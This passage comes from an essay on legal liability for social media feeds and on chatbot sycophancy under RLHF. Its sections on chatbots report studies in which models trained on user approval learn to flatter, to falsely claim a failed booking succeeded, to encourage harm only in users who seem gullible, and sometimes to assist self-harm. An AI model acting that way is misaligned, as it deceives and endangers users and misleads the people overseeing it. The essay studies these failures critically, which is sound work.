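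The federal appeals court in Philadelphia soon used this reasoning against a platform. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after TikTok recommended videos of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves on camera. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court held that if a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's speech under Section 230, not information "provided" by someone else. Her mother could therefore sue over the recommendations. The court left open whether Section 230 would protect TikTok if a child found the videos by searching.

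A platform challenging a regulation does best to describe its feed as its own editorial judgment, but when sued over a harmful post, it does best to say that a user wrote the post and the system passed it to people likely to want it. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any independent standards about content, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether such a feed expresses anything. A company that could prove its feed merely mirrors its users might therefore lose its free speech defence.

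The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. The editor of an anthology expresses a judgment by selecting the poems, but the poets still wrote them. Judge Ryan Nelson thinks Section 230 should not cover recommendation algorithms, but he concedes in *Doe 1* that whether ranking is speech and whether it is the platform's own content are distinct questions, and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has reconciled them. The anthology comparison doesn't settle a case like Anderson's, where the complaint is that TikTok sent a particular video to a ten-year-old, because the video and the decision to send it were both necessary for the harm.

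The judges in *Doe 1* also disagreed about which feeds deserve less protection. Nelson wanted to wait for a case about a modern, personalised feed, which he considers further from traditional publishing than the 2009 system. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, saw no such difference, reasoning that any recommendation carries a message from the company that makes it. Nelson's view is a particular problem for the mirror claim, because operators often cite personalisation as evidence that a feed reflects the user.

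The two women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported in June that Meta opposed the request. Goldman also objected to the judges' doubts about Section 230 in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. He called the attacks a terrible tragedy but thought the facts sounded like a straightforward case for protection.

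A platform might also lose its Section 230 and First Amendment defences at once. One would expect that the more a feed counts as the company's own expression, the less Section 230 covers it and the more the First Amendment does. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an August 5, 2026 order that casts doubt on this trade-off. Federal judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that stops platforms from giving minors addictive, algorithm-driven feeds unless a parent consents.

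### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can try to make the authorship of posts irrelevant by bringing a design claim, which is a lawsuit over how a company built its product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the model for such claims, the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let them sue. The danger they described came from the filter and did not depend on anything other users posted.

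Lawyers for children and parents have since applied this approach to features that keep people on an app. A 20-year-old Californian, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, brought the first case about social media addiction to reach a jury, against Meta and YouTube. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her likes, and that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They showed the jury a Meta memo which found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

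Mark Zuckerberg, questioned about such documents, asked why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience. This is a version of the mirror claim based on demand, in which people stay because they like what they get. But people also keep scrolling on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and the argument is weaker still for children, because the law generally doesn't leave such choices to them alone.

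The companies mostly disputed causation. They cited records of emotional and physical abuse at home and noted that Kaley's therapist had never documented social media as a factor in her problems. YouTube also argued that it is more like television than a social network, and that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos because of Section 230. Kaley had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that it was the only or main cause. On March 25, 2026, the jurors found both companies negligent. They also found that each company knew its design was dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors and failed to give an adequate warning. Nine of the twelve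 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. On June 9 Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar (2026), she held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) adds that she rejected a First Amendment defence. Both companies have said they will appeal.

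A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case depended less on ranking. The state argued, under its consumer protection laws, that Meta had misled the public about its platforms' safety and had enabled the sexual exploitation of children. A false statement about safety is the company's own speech, so Meta could hardly say that its users had provided it. On August 7, Claims Journal reported a further order in New Mexico, for $567 million towards a teen mental health fund.

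### What the Ninth Circuit decided in August

About 2,400 similar lawsuits are before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, and roughly 3,300 more are in California's state courts, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers has been more cautious than Kuhl. She reviewed the complaints feature by feature and held that Section 230 bars claims about features that amount to publishing other people's posts, including endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement. She let other claims proceed, such as those about weak parental controls. Her ruling therefore partly barred claims over the endless feed, which the Los Angeles jury was allowed to consider.

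Meta appealed the parts it had lost, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 10, 2026. Some laws give a defendant immunity from suit, or a right not to stand trial. A defendant who is denied that right may appeal at once, because an appeal after the trial would be too late to restore it. The judges held that Section 230 gives only a defence to liability, which a company can still use on appeal after losing at trial.

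The ruling therefore did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about design. Judges can still dismiss weak cases early, but the ruling means that a company whose request for dismissal fails must normally go through a trial, with its internal documents and executives in public view, before an appeal court considers its defence.

### The settlement with the states

Meta's next trial started eight days later. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of the states to put their claims to a jury, and they expected the trial to last into October. On August 26 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It admitted no wrongdoing.

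Meta will pay at least $12 billion and up to $17.1 billion under the settlement described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). It must limit teenagers' access at night and their total time each day, stop some notifications, hide like counts by default and show prompts encouraging users to end long sessions. Teenagers must be able to switch to a newest-first feed that isn't personalised. Within a year, Meta must also sort its users into under-13s, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to its staff, systems and raw data, but most of the auditor's recommendations won't bind the company.

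The remaining money depends on Meta's rivals. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), the states won't receive about $5.3 billion of it until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each contribute a similar sum. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among these rivals. If the rivals meet these conditions, Meta will lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. This addresses companies' frequent complaint that a platform that restrains itself alone will lose teenagers to one that doesn't.

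The settlement requires little change to ranking. The newest-first feed is optional, so a teenager who never changes the setting keeps a feed ranked by whatever objective Meta prefers, and the terms don't address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too heavily on parental controls and doesn't change the default algorithms that keep children from leaving. Time limits cap the effect of a ranking system, whatever its objective, but they don't bring the feed closer to what its users want.

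### Can anyone separate design from content?

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the distinction between design and content is false. He asks readers to imagine Instagram with its endless feed, autoplay and notifications intact, but showing only videos of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted or sue, he says. On this view, the harm comes from the videos, and lawyers have relabelled an old complaint about content to get around Section 230.

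The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over how the service delivers posts, whatever the posts contain. They called Instagram and YouTube a "digital casino", and the judge's instruction held them to that theory. Masnick's example shows that design is harmless without appealing content, but not that design adds no harm when the content is appealing. An open medicine cabinet wouldn't hurt a child if it were empty, but leaving a full one open is still dangerous. To separate the effects of design and content, researchers could show two groups of users the same videos, one group in an endless feed and the other in a feed that stops.

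The Ninth Circuit asks what the claimed legal duty would require. If a company could comply only by monitoring what users post, Section 230 bars the claim. Demoting hateful posts would require that monitoring, but turning off autoplay at midnight would not. Ranking falls in between. An operator can reduce the weight on replies without looking at any posts, as the plaintiffs in *Doe 1* might have wanted, but the purpose and effect would be to change which posts people see. This is why design claims have gone furthest against notifications and filters and remain weakest against ranking, the part of a feed that the mirror claim is about.

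Goldman worries about how far design claims will extend. He cites a Rhode Island case about Tip411, a service that passes anonymous tips to the police. Someone used it to send false and harassing tips about a man, who sued the company, claiming that its product was defective and lacked adequate warnings. The court let him proceed. Goldman asks what warning would have changed the behaviour of the person who sent the tips. The case differs from *K.G.M.*, where the alleged defect acted on the person who was injured. Here a user's lies harmed the man, so the product claim comes much closer to blaming the service for what someone else wrote.

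Even judges who want a narrower Section 230 may not welcome these lawsuits. Nelson suspects that the product liability claims in *Doe 1* would fail under California law because Facebook isn't a tangible product. The Los Angeles verdict partly avoids that problem because it rests on negligence.

Causation is a more serious difficulty. Meta said after the verdict that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and the jury could find several other explanations in Kaley's history. "Substantial factor" is a lenient standard, and it should be when several causes combine, because otherwise each responsible party could avoid liability by pointing to the other causes. But a finding about one woman, which two of the twelve jurors rejected, can't establish how often Instagram harms teenagers. The political experiments on feeds don't help much either way,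 because they studied adults' opinions.

Critics also expect harm to free speech. Companies that can't tell in advance which features a jury will call defective may remove useful ones, or keep young people out. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports the concern that the states obtained concessions that would not have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them. The age checks support part of this worry, because Meta can't identify teenagers without also estimating the ages of adults. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, defends the deal as imperfect but full of protections that campaigners had sought for years, including age checks. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, also a children's advocacy group, goes further and argues that Meta has admitted that law enforcers can regulate design. Her argument overstates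 what the settlement shows, because a company may agree to terms that no court could have forced on it, particularly when the alternative is a trial in which, as Meta had said in July, the states were seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties.

### The European approach

European law also protects services that host other people's posts, but the protection depends more on the service being neutral. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content unless it knows of the content and fails to act quickly. A host loses this exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a marketplace plays such a role when it helps sellers optimise or promote particular offers.

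The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that a platform doesn't acquire specific knowledge of illegal videos merely because it automatically recommends videos to users according to their profiles. A feed's operator can therefore often expect similar protection from liability for a single unlawful post in Europe and in California, though in Europe a clear complaint about the post can end that protection.

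The Digital Services Act adds duties that don't depend on any post being unlawful. All but the smallest platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. In addition, they must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to minors and to mental health. An operator can't meet this last duty by saying that users supplied the posts, because the duty covers what its own system does with them. The regulator enforces it directly, so nobody has to prove that the feed made a particular person ill.

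The European Commission has begun to apply these rules to addictive design. It opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and one against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram, that May. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok disputed the finding, which is not a final decision that the company is liable. Such a decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

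## Does a chatbot trained on approval still reflect its user?

A feed arranges posts that other people wrote, so its operator can always point to an author. A chatbot writes its own answers, so an operator who calls it a mirror must mean that those answers follow from what the user asked, believes or wants. How far that is true depends on the training.

A language model that has only learned to predict text is fairly close to a mirror. Given the opening of an angry letter claiming that nobody ever landed on the moon, it will probably continue with more anger and more of the same claim, because letters like that usually do. Given the opening of an astronomy lecture, it will continue in the voice of an astronomer. The model doesn't predict how the reader will react, so it meets the selection condition. But it continues the text whether or not the text expresses the user's opinion. A historian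 who pasted in the letter to study it would get the same continuation as the person who wrote it.

Some agreement with users may therefore come from training on ordinary human writing, in which people often side with whoever they are talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is unclear how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from this first stage and how much from later training. This uncertainty helps operators, who can say that the model learned flattery from people. But sycophancy often increases during the later training, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), and the operator decides what counts as a good answer at that stage.

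### How agreement becomes a reward

RLHF begins with a rater comparing two answers to the same request and picking the better one. Suppose the request is, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, so which museums should I see there?" One answer calls Sydney the capital and lists its museums. The other first explains that the capital is Canberra. Some raters will prefer the first answer because it is friendlier and gets to the point, and others because they also think Sydney is the capital.

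The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here y and y′ are the two answers, r(y) is the score of answer y, and e is about 2.718. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The developer sets the scores to best match the raters' choices. If raters picked the agreeing answer 73% of the time, it ends up scoring one point higher. The reward model is trained only on these choices, with no separate check on whether an answer is true, so it learns whatever made raters choose as they did.

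Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that training on approval can favour agreement. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they analysed human comparisons published by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The paper reports that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues add that the raters' preference remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

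In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. It also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model, since a chatbot that chased the score without limit might produce strange text that the reward model happened to like. If the training works perfectly, the result is

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where p_old(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to this request, p_new(y) is the probability after training, and r(y) is the score. β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the scores change the model more. Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of this one.)

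Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time before training, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 3.17, which is a probability of 76%. The table gives the results for other ratings and penalties.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Its advantage in score | β | Agreement after training (30% before) |
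|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 76% |
| 45% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 5% |

In the third row, raters only slightly prefer agreement, but training with a weak penalty produces a chatbot that agrees three times out of four. In the last row, the same training nearly eliminates agreement because raters slightly prefer disagreement. The user's question and mistaken belief are the same in every row. The operator can change the agreement rate from 39% to 76% by setting β, so the chatbot fails the objective condition.

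### When the training makes sycophancy worse

In the table, all agreeing answers are equally good, but real ones vary. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, on a given request, training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. This amounts to comparing the average scores if the penalty is strong, but if it is weak, the highest-scoring answers count for much more, and a few of them can reverse the result.

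Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and harmless, and raters prefer them to a correction 55% of the time. The rest are dangerous, and raters prefer the correction 99% of the time. The average score then favours correction by 0.28. Light training (β = 10) slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 29.6%, but stronger training raises it, to 37% at β = 0.5 and 74% at β = 0.1. By then the chatbot has stopped giving the dangerous answers and gives the pleasant ones far more often, so a developer who tested only for dangerous agreement would think the training had worked.

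The size of the shift also depends on how consistent the original model's answers were. If it agreed with the mistaken user only once in a thousand times, the training that raised agreement from 30% to 76% would still leave it below 1%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the original model's answers were split.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

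On most prompts, then, the reward favoured the truth. The researchers next generated several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user rose on prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. A chatbot that had completed the full training was more sycophantic overall than its earlier version.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that sycophancy is built into this kind of training. A rater asked which answer is better has to reduce many considerations to one choice, and agreement is a simple feature that still comes through in that choice. On this view, collecting more comparisons won't help, because the fault lies in the question raters are asked. The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues supports that last point, since the bias remains even when they assume unlimited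 data. Developers may still be able to fix the fault, because they can change the reward as well as the data, and the reward already favours correction on most prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that it matters who rates the answers. If users rate the answers to their own questions, those who are mistaken will tend to reward answers that repeat their mistake. An independent rater may recognize the mistake. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

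### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked the question. In spring 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI relied more on these ratings to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates a model by having it write answers, scoring them on several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior, much as the weights on likes and replies shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its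 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. It decided to trust the users' approval over the testers' doubts.

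The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people rate a chatbot higher when it flatters them, flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on their ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

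In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, on May 2, it called the release "the wrong call". OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, let some users try new versions first, and hold back a model over its behaviour even when the measurements looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the explanation but thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

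The episode comes close to an experiment on the mirror claim. Someone who typed the same question on April 23 and April 26 could get a sober answer on the first date and flattery on the second, even if their beliefs and wishes hadn't changed. OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", though it could have argued that the new model reflected its users more closely because their ratings had more weight in its training.

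The episode can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and the two posts don't make clear how much earlier versions had used such ratings.

### Learning which users to flatter

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot's only reward is its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to favor answers that got a thumbs-up and avoid those that got a thumbs-down.

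The simulated users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs, asked whether to try something harmful, asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot said so. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

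The encouragement and the political agreement at least repeated something the user had expressed, but the lie about the booking did not, because the user wanted a ticket. All three responses had a high expected rating in common.

In a further experiment with the personal problems, most simulated users rewarded good advice, and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text for the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. It did not need to be told that these users were gullible, because it could learn to recognise them from other cues.

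This chatbot clearly fails the selection condition, because it uses the user's character only to predict how the user will rate the answer. A company could still truthfully call it highly personalised, since its answers depend on the user's character more than they did before training.

Williams and colleagues created the susceptible users themselves, so the experiment can't show how many real ones exist or how they behave. They argue that this matters less because a small minority was enough for the model to learn the harmful behaviour. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to give clear results. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the behaviour.

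A real chatbot can learn about its user from earlier conversations. Jain and colleagues found that a stored profile made personal advice more agreeable from Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4 (by 33%) and GPT 4.1 Mini (by 16%). A profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversation history made it 25% more agreeable.

Jain and colleagues separately tested whether explanations of political topics moved towards the participant's own views. They moved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the politics of 45% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%. This shift is closer to reflection than flattery is, because it requires the model to be right about the person, whereas a model can tell anyone that they made a good decision.

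Operators can also train on engagement instead of ratings. Williams and colleagues note that this suits companies' commercial interests, and that some companies have already retrained chatbots on data from real use. The temptation is greatest for companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their findings give some idea of what training on engagement might reward. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot had claimed to be sentient.

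An operator that trained a chatbot for longer conversations might therefore teach it to declare love and claim feelings. The figures don't prove that this would work, since people who are already absorbed in a chatbot may both talk longer and invite romance. Also, most of these chats were with ChatGPT, which isn't sold as a companion.

### What agreement does to the user

According to research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, a chatbot may tell both people in a moral conflict that they are right if each describes it from their own side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people.

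The researchers first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

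Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

| Effect of the endorsing answers, compared with the disapproving ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
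|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. The effect was about as strong when the researchers said a human had written the answer, and whether its style was warm or neutral made little difference.

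The researchers assigned the answers at random, which provides the comparison the influence condition requires. A single conversation changed what people believed about their own conduct.

The experiments lacked a neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more humble. The experiments also mostly measured intentions, and Reddit voters have their own standards of good behaviour. This evidence doesn't show that asking a chatbot made any couple's quarrel last longer.

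Participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, had more trust in the chatbot that gave them, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described that chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which weakens the defence that users knowingly choose flattery. When someone asks for an honest opinion and rates a flattering answer highly because it seems honest, the operator sees only the high rating.

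### Beliefs that grow between user and chatbot

Since 2025, journalists, doctors and plaintiffs have described people who came to hold bizarre beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Some believed they had made a scientific breakthrough or woken a conscious machine. One explanation compares this to *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot endorses it, the user becomes more convinced and says something stronger, and the chatbot endorses that too.

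The reports alone can't confirm this. People have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television, without the technology causing them. A person who was already becoming ill might spend whole nights talking to a chatbot, and the same illness might have developed without it. The reports come from cases that went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, or were talked out of a strange idea.

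In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who updates every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. They find that even this user can spiral into delusion when the chatbot is sycophantic. Preventing the chatbot from stating falsehoods doesn't remove the danger, and neither does warning the user that it may be sycophantic.

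An invented example shows how true statements can mislead. A user thinks a theory has a 60% chance of being right. Ten facts bear on it. Five are each twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true, and the other five are each twice as likely if it is false. The chatbot mentions only the five favourable facts. If the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds double five times, from 1.5 to 48, and the user becomes 98% sure. All ten facts together would have left the user at 60%.

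A simulation shows that a spiral can happen, but not that it explains the reported cases. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for evidence in 390,447 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people, apparently the same group that Moore and colleagues studied. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. About 15% of the users' messages did, and 29% of the chatbots'.

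Mehta and colleagues then tried to predict these labels from earlier messages in two ways. In the first version, the user influenced the chatbot but not the reverse, which is the mirror claim in statistical form. In the second, influence ran in both directions, and this version fitted the data much better. The researchers also estimated how long each kind of influence lasted and its average strength.

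| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Messages until half the influence is gone | Average strength (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A strength of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that the next message endorses a delusion, while 0.24 raises them by about a quarter. A user's delusional message has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that fades almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages matter more over a long conversation. About a quarter of one such message's influence remains after five more of the chatbot's replies.

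*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that a chatbot adapts to whatever text it receives. As a conversation grows, more of that text is the chatbot's own. If it told the user an hour ago that their theory would change physics, its later replies build on that claim, and by then they reflect what it has already said at least as much as they reflect the user.

Mehta and colleagues are careful about what they conclude, because one series of messages can help predict another without causing it. If a conversation stays on the same strange topic for an hour, the chatbot's earlier messages will predict its later ones even if both simply follow the topic. An experiment would show whether one causes the other, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional. The labels are also imperfect, and they record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Because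 every participant had come to harm, the study can't show what share of users is at risk, or why most people can chat for months without losing touch with reality.

The logs are better evidence of how the chatbots behaved. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in at least 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Whatever first caused these users' beliefs, the operator can't excuse such replies by pointing to the user's state of mind, because that state of mind was the reason to answer differently.

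### Users who see themselves in the mirror

Some users blame themselves for a chatbot's flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user argued that the chatbot reflects the structure of a person's thinking, so someone with contradictory ideas naturally gets a yes-man. Another thought that all users shape ChatGPT collectively, and that other people were getting irritating flattery because this user liked affirmation. Others blamed RLHF, or suspected that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to keep people subscribed.

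The self-critical users are partly right. Several reported that wording changes the answer. One said that the chatbot gave an alarming reply when they mentioned having felt ill and asked whether bananas cause allergies, but a balanced one when they asked for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. The idea of collective shaping also resembles what happens when a company trains on everyone's ratings. But neither theory explains why users got praise from ChatGPT and criticism from a rival for the same prompt. And if users have to learn neutral phrasing to get an honest answer, the operator has chosen a default in which people who haven't learned it get flattery.

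Noshin and colleagues also found users who wanted the agreement. Some were recovering from abuse or lived alone, and said the chatbot's validation had helped them through a crisis. Affirmation isn't always sycophancy, and people who need comfort may know that they need it. These accounts support letting people ask for warmth, but they don't rule out that the same people would have done as well with a kind chatbot that also disagreed with them.

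### Which models do better, and what helps

The studies disagree about how far newer models have improved. Jain and colleagues found only one model, GPT 5.1, that was unaffected by either a user's history or a stored profile, and it was among the newest they tested. Yet Moore and colleagues saw sycophancy and delusional content in conversations with GPT-5, its immediate predecessor. Results may also depend on how researchers reach the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the apps people use, and compares those apps with the direct connections that programmers use. All the models in these studies have newer successors, but the differences between them still show that a developer can reduce agreement without waiting for users to change.

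The most direct remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. In the first worked example, where agreeing answers scored one point higher, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. They have not tested their version, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a chatbot agrees by leaving things out. The developer must also know which of the user's beliefs are false, and in a quarrel between friends there may be no fact to check.

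Williams and colleagues had less success with adding ordinary safety training. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, the chatbot kept encouraging harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, while its scores on standard safety tests improved. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

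Changing the chatbot's tone is unlikely to help much, since Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral tone left the effect on people's judgment intact. Starting a new conversation may do more, and Anthropic recommends it to users who notice sycophancy. If Mehta and colleagues are right that a chatbot's own earlier messages most strongly influence what it says next, a new conversation removes that influence, unless a memory feature carries the old one over. With billions of messages a week, some chatbots will endorse a delusion, and most tests check only whether they do. Mehta and colleagues want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover afterward, too.

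## Does asking for an output make the user its author?

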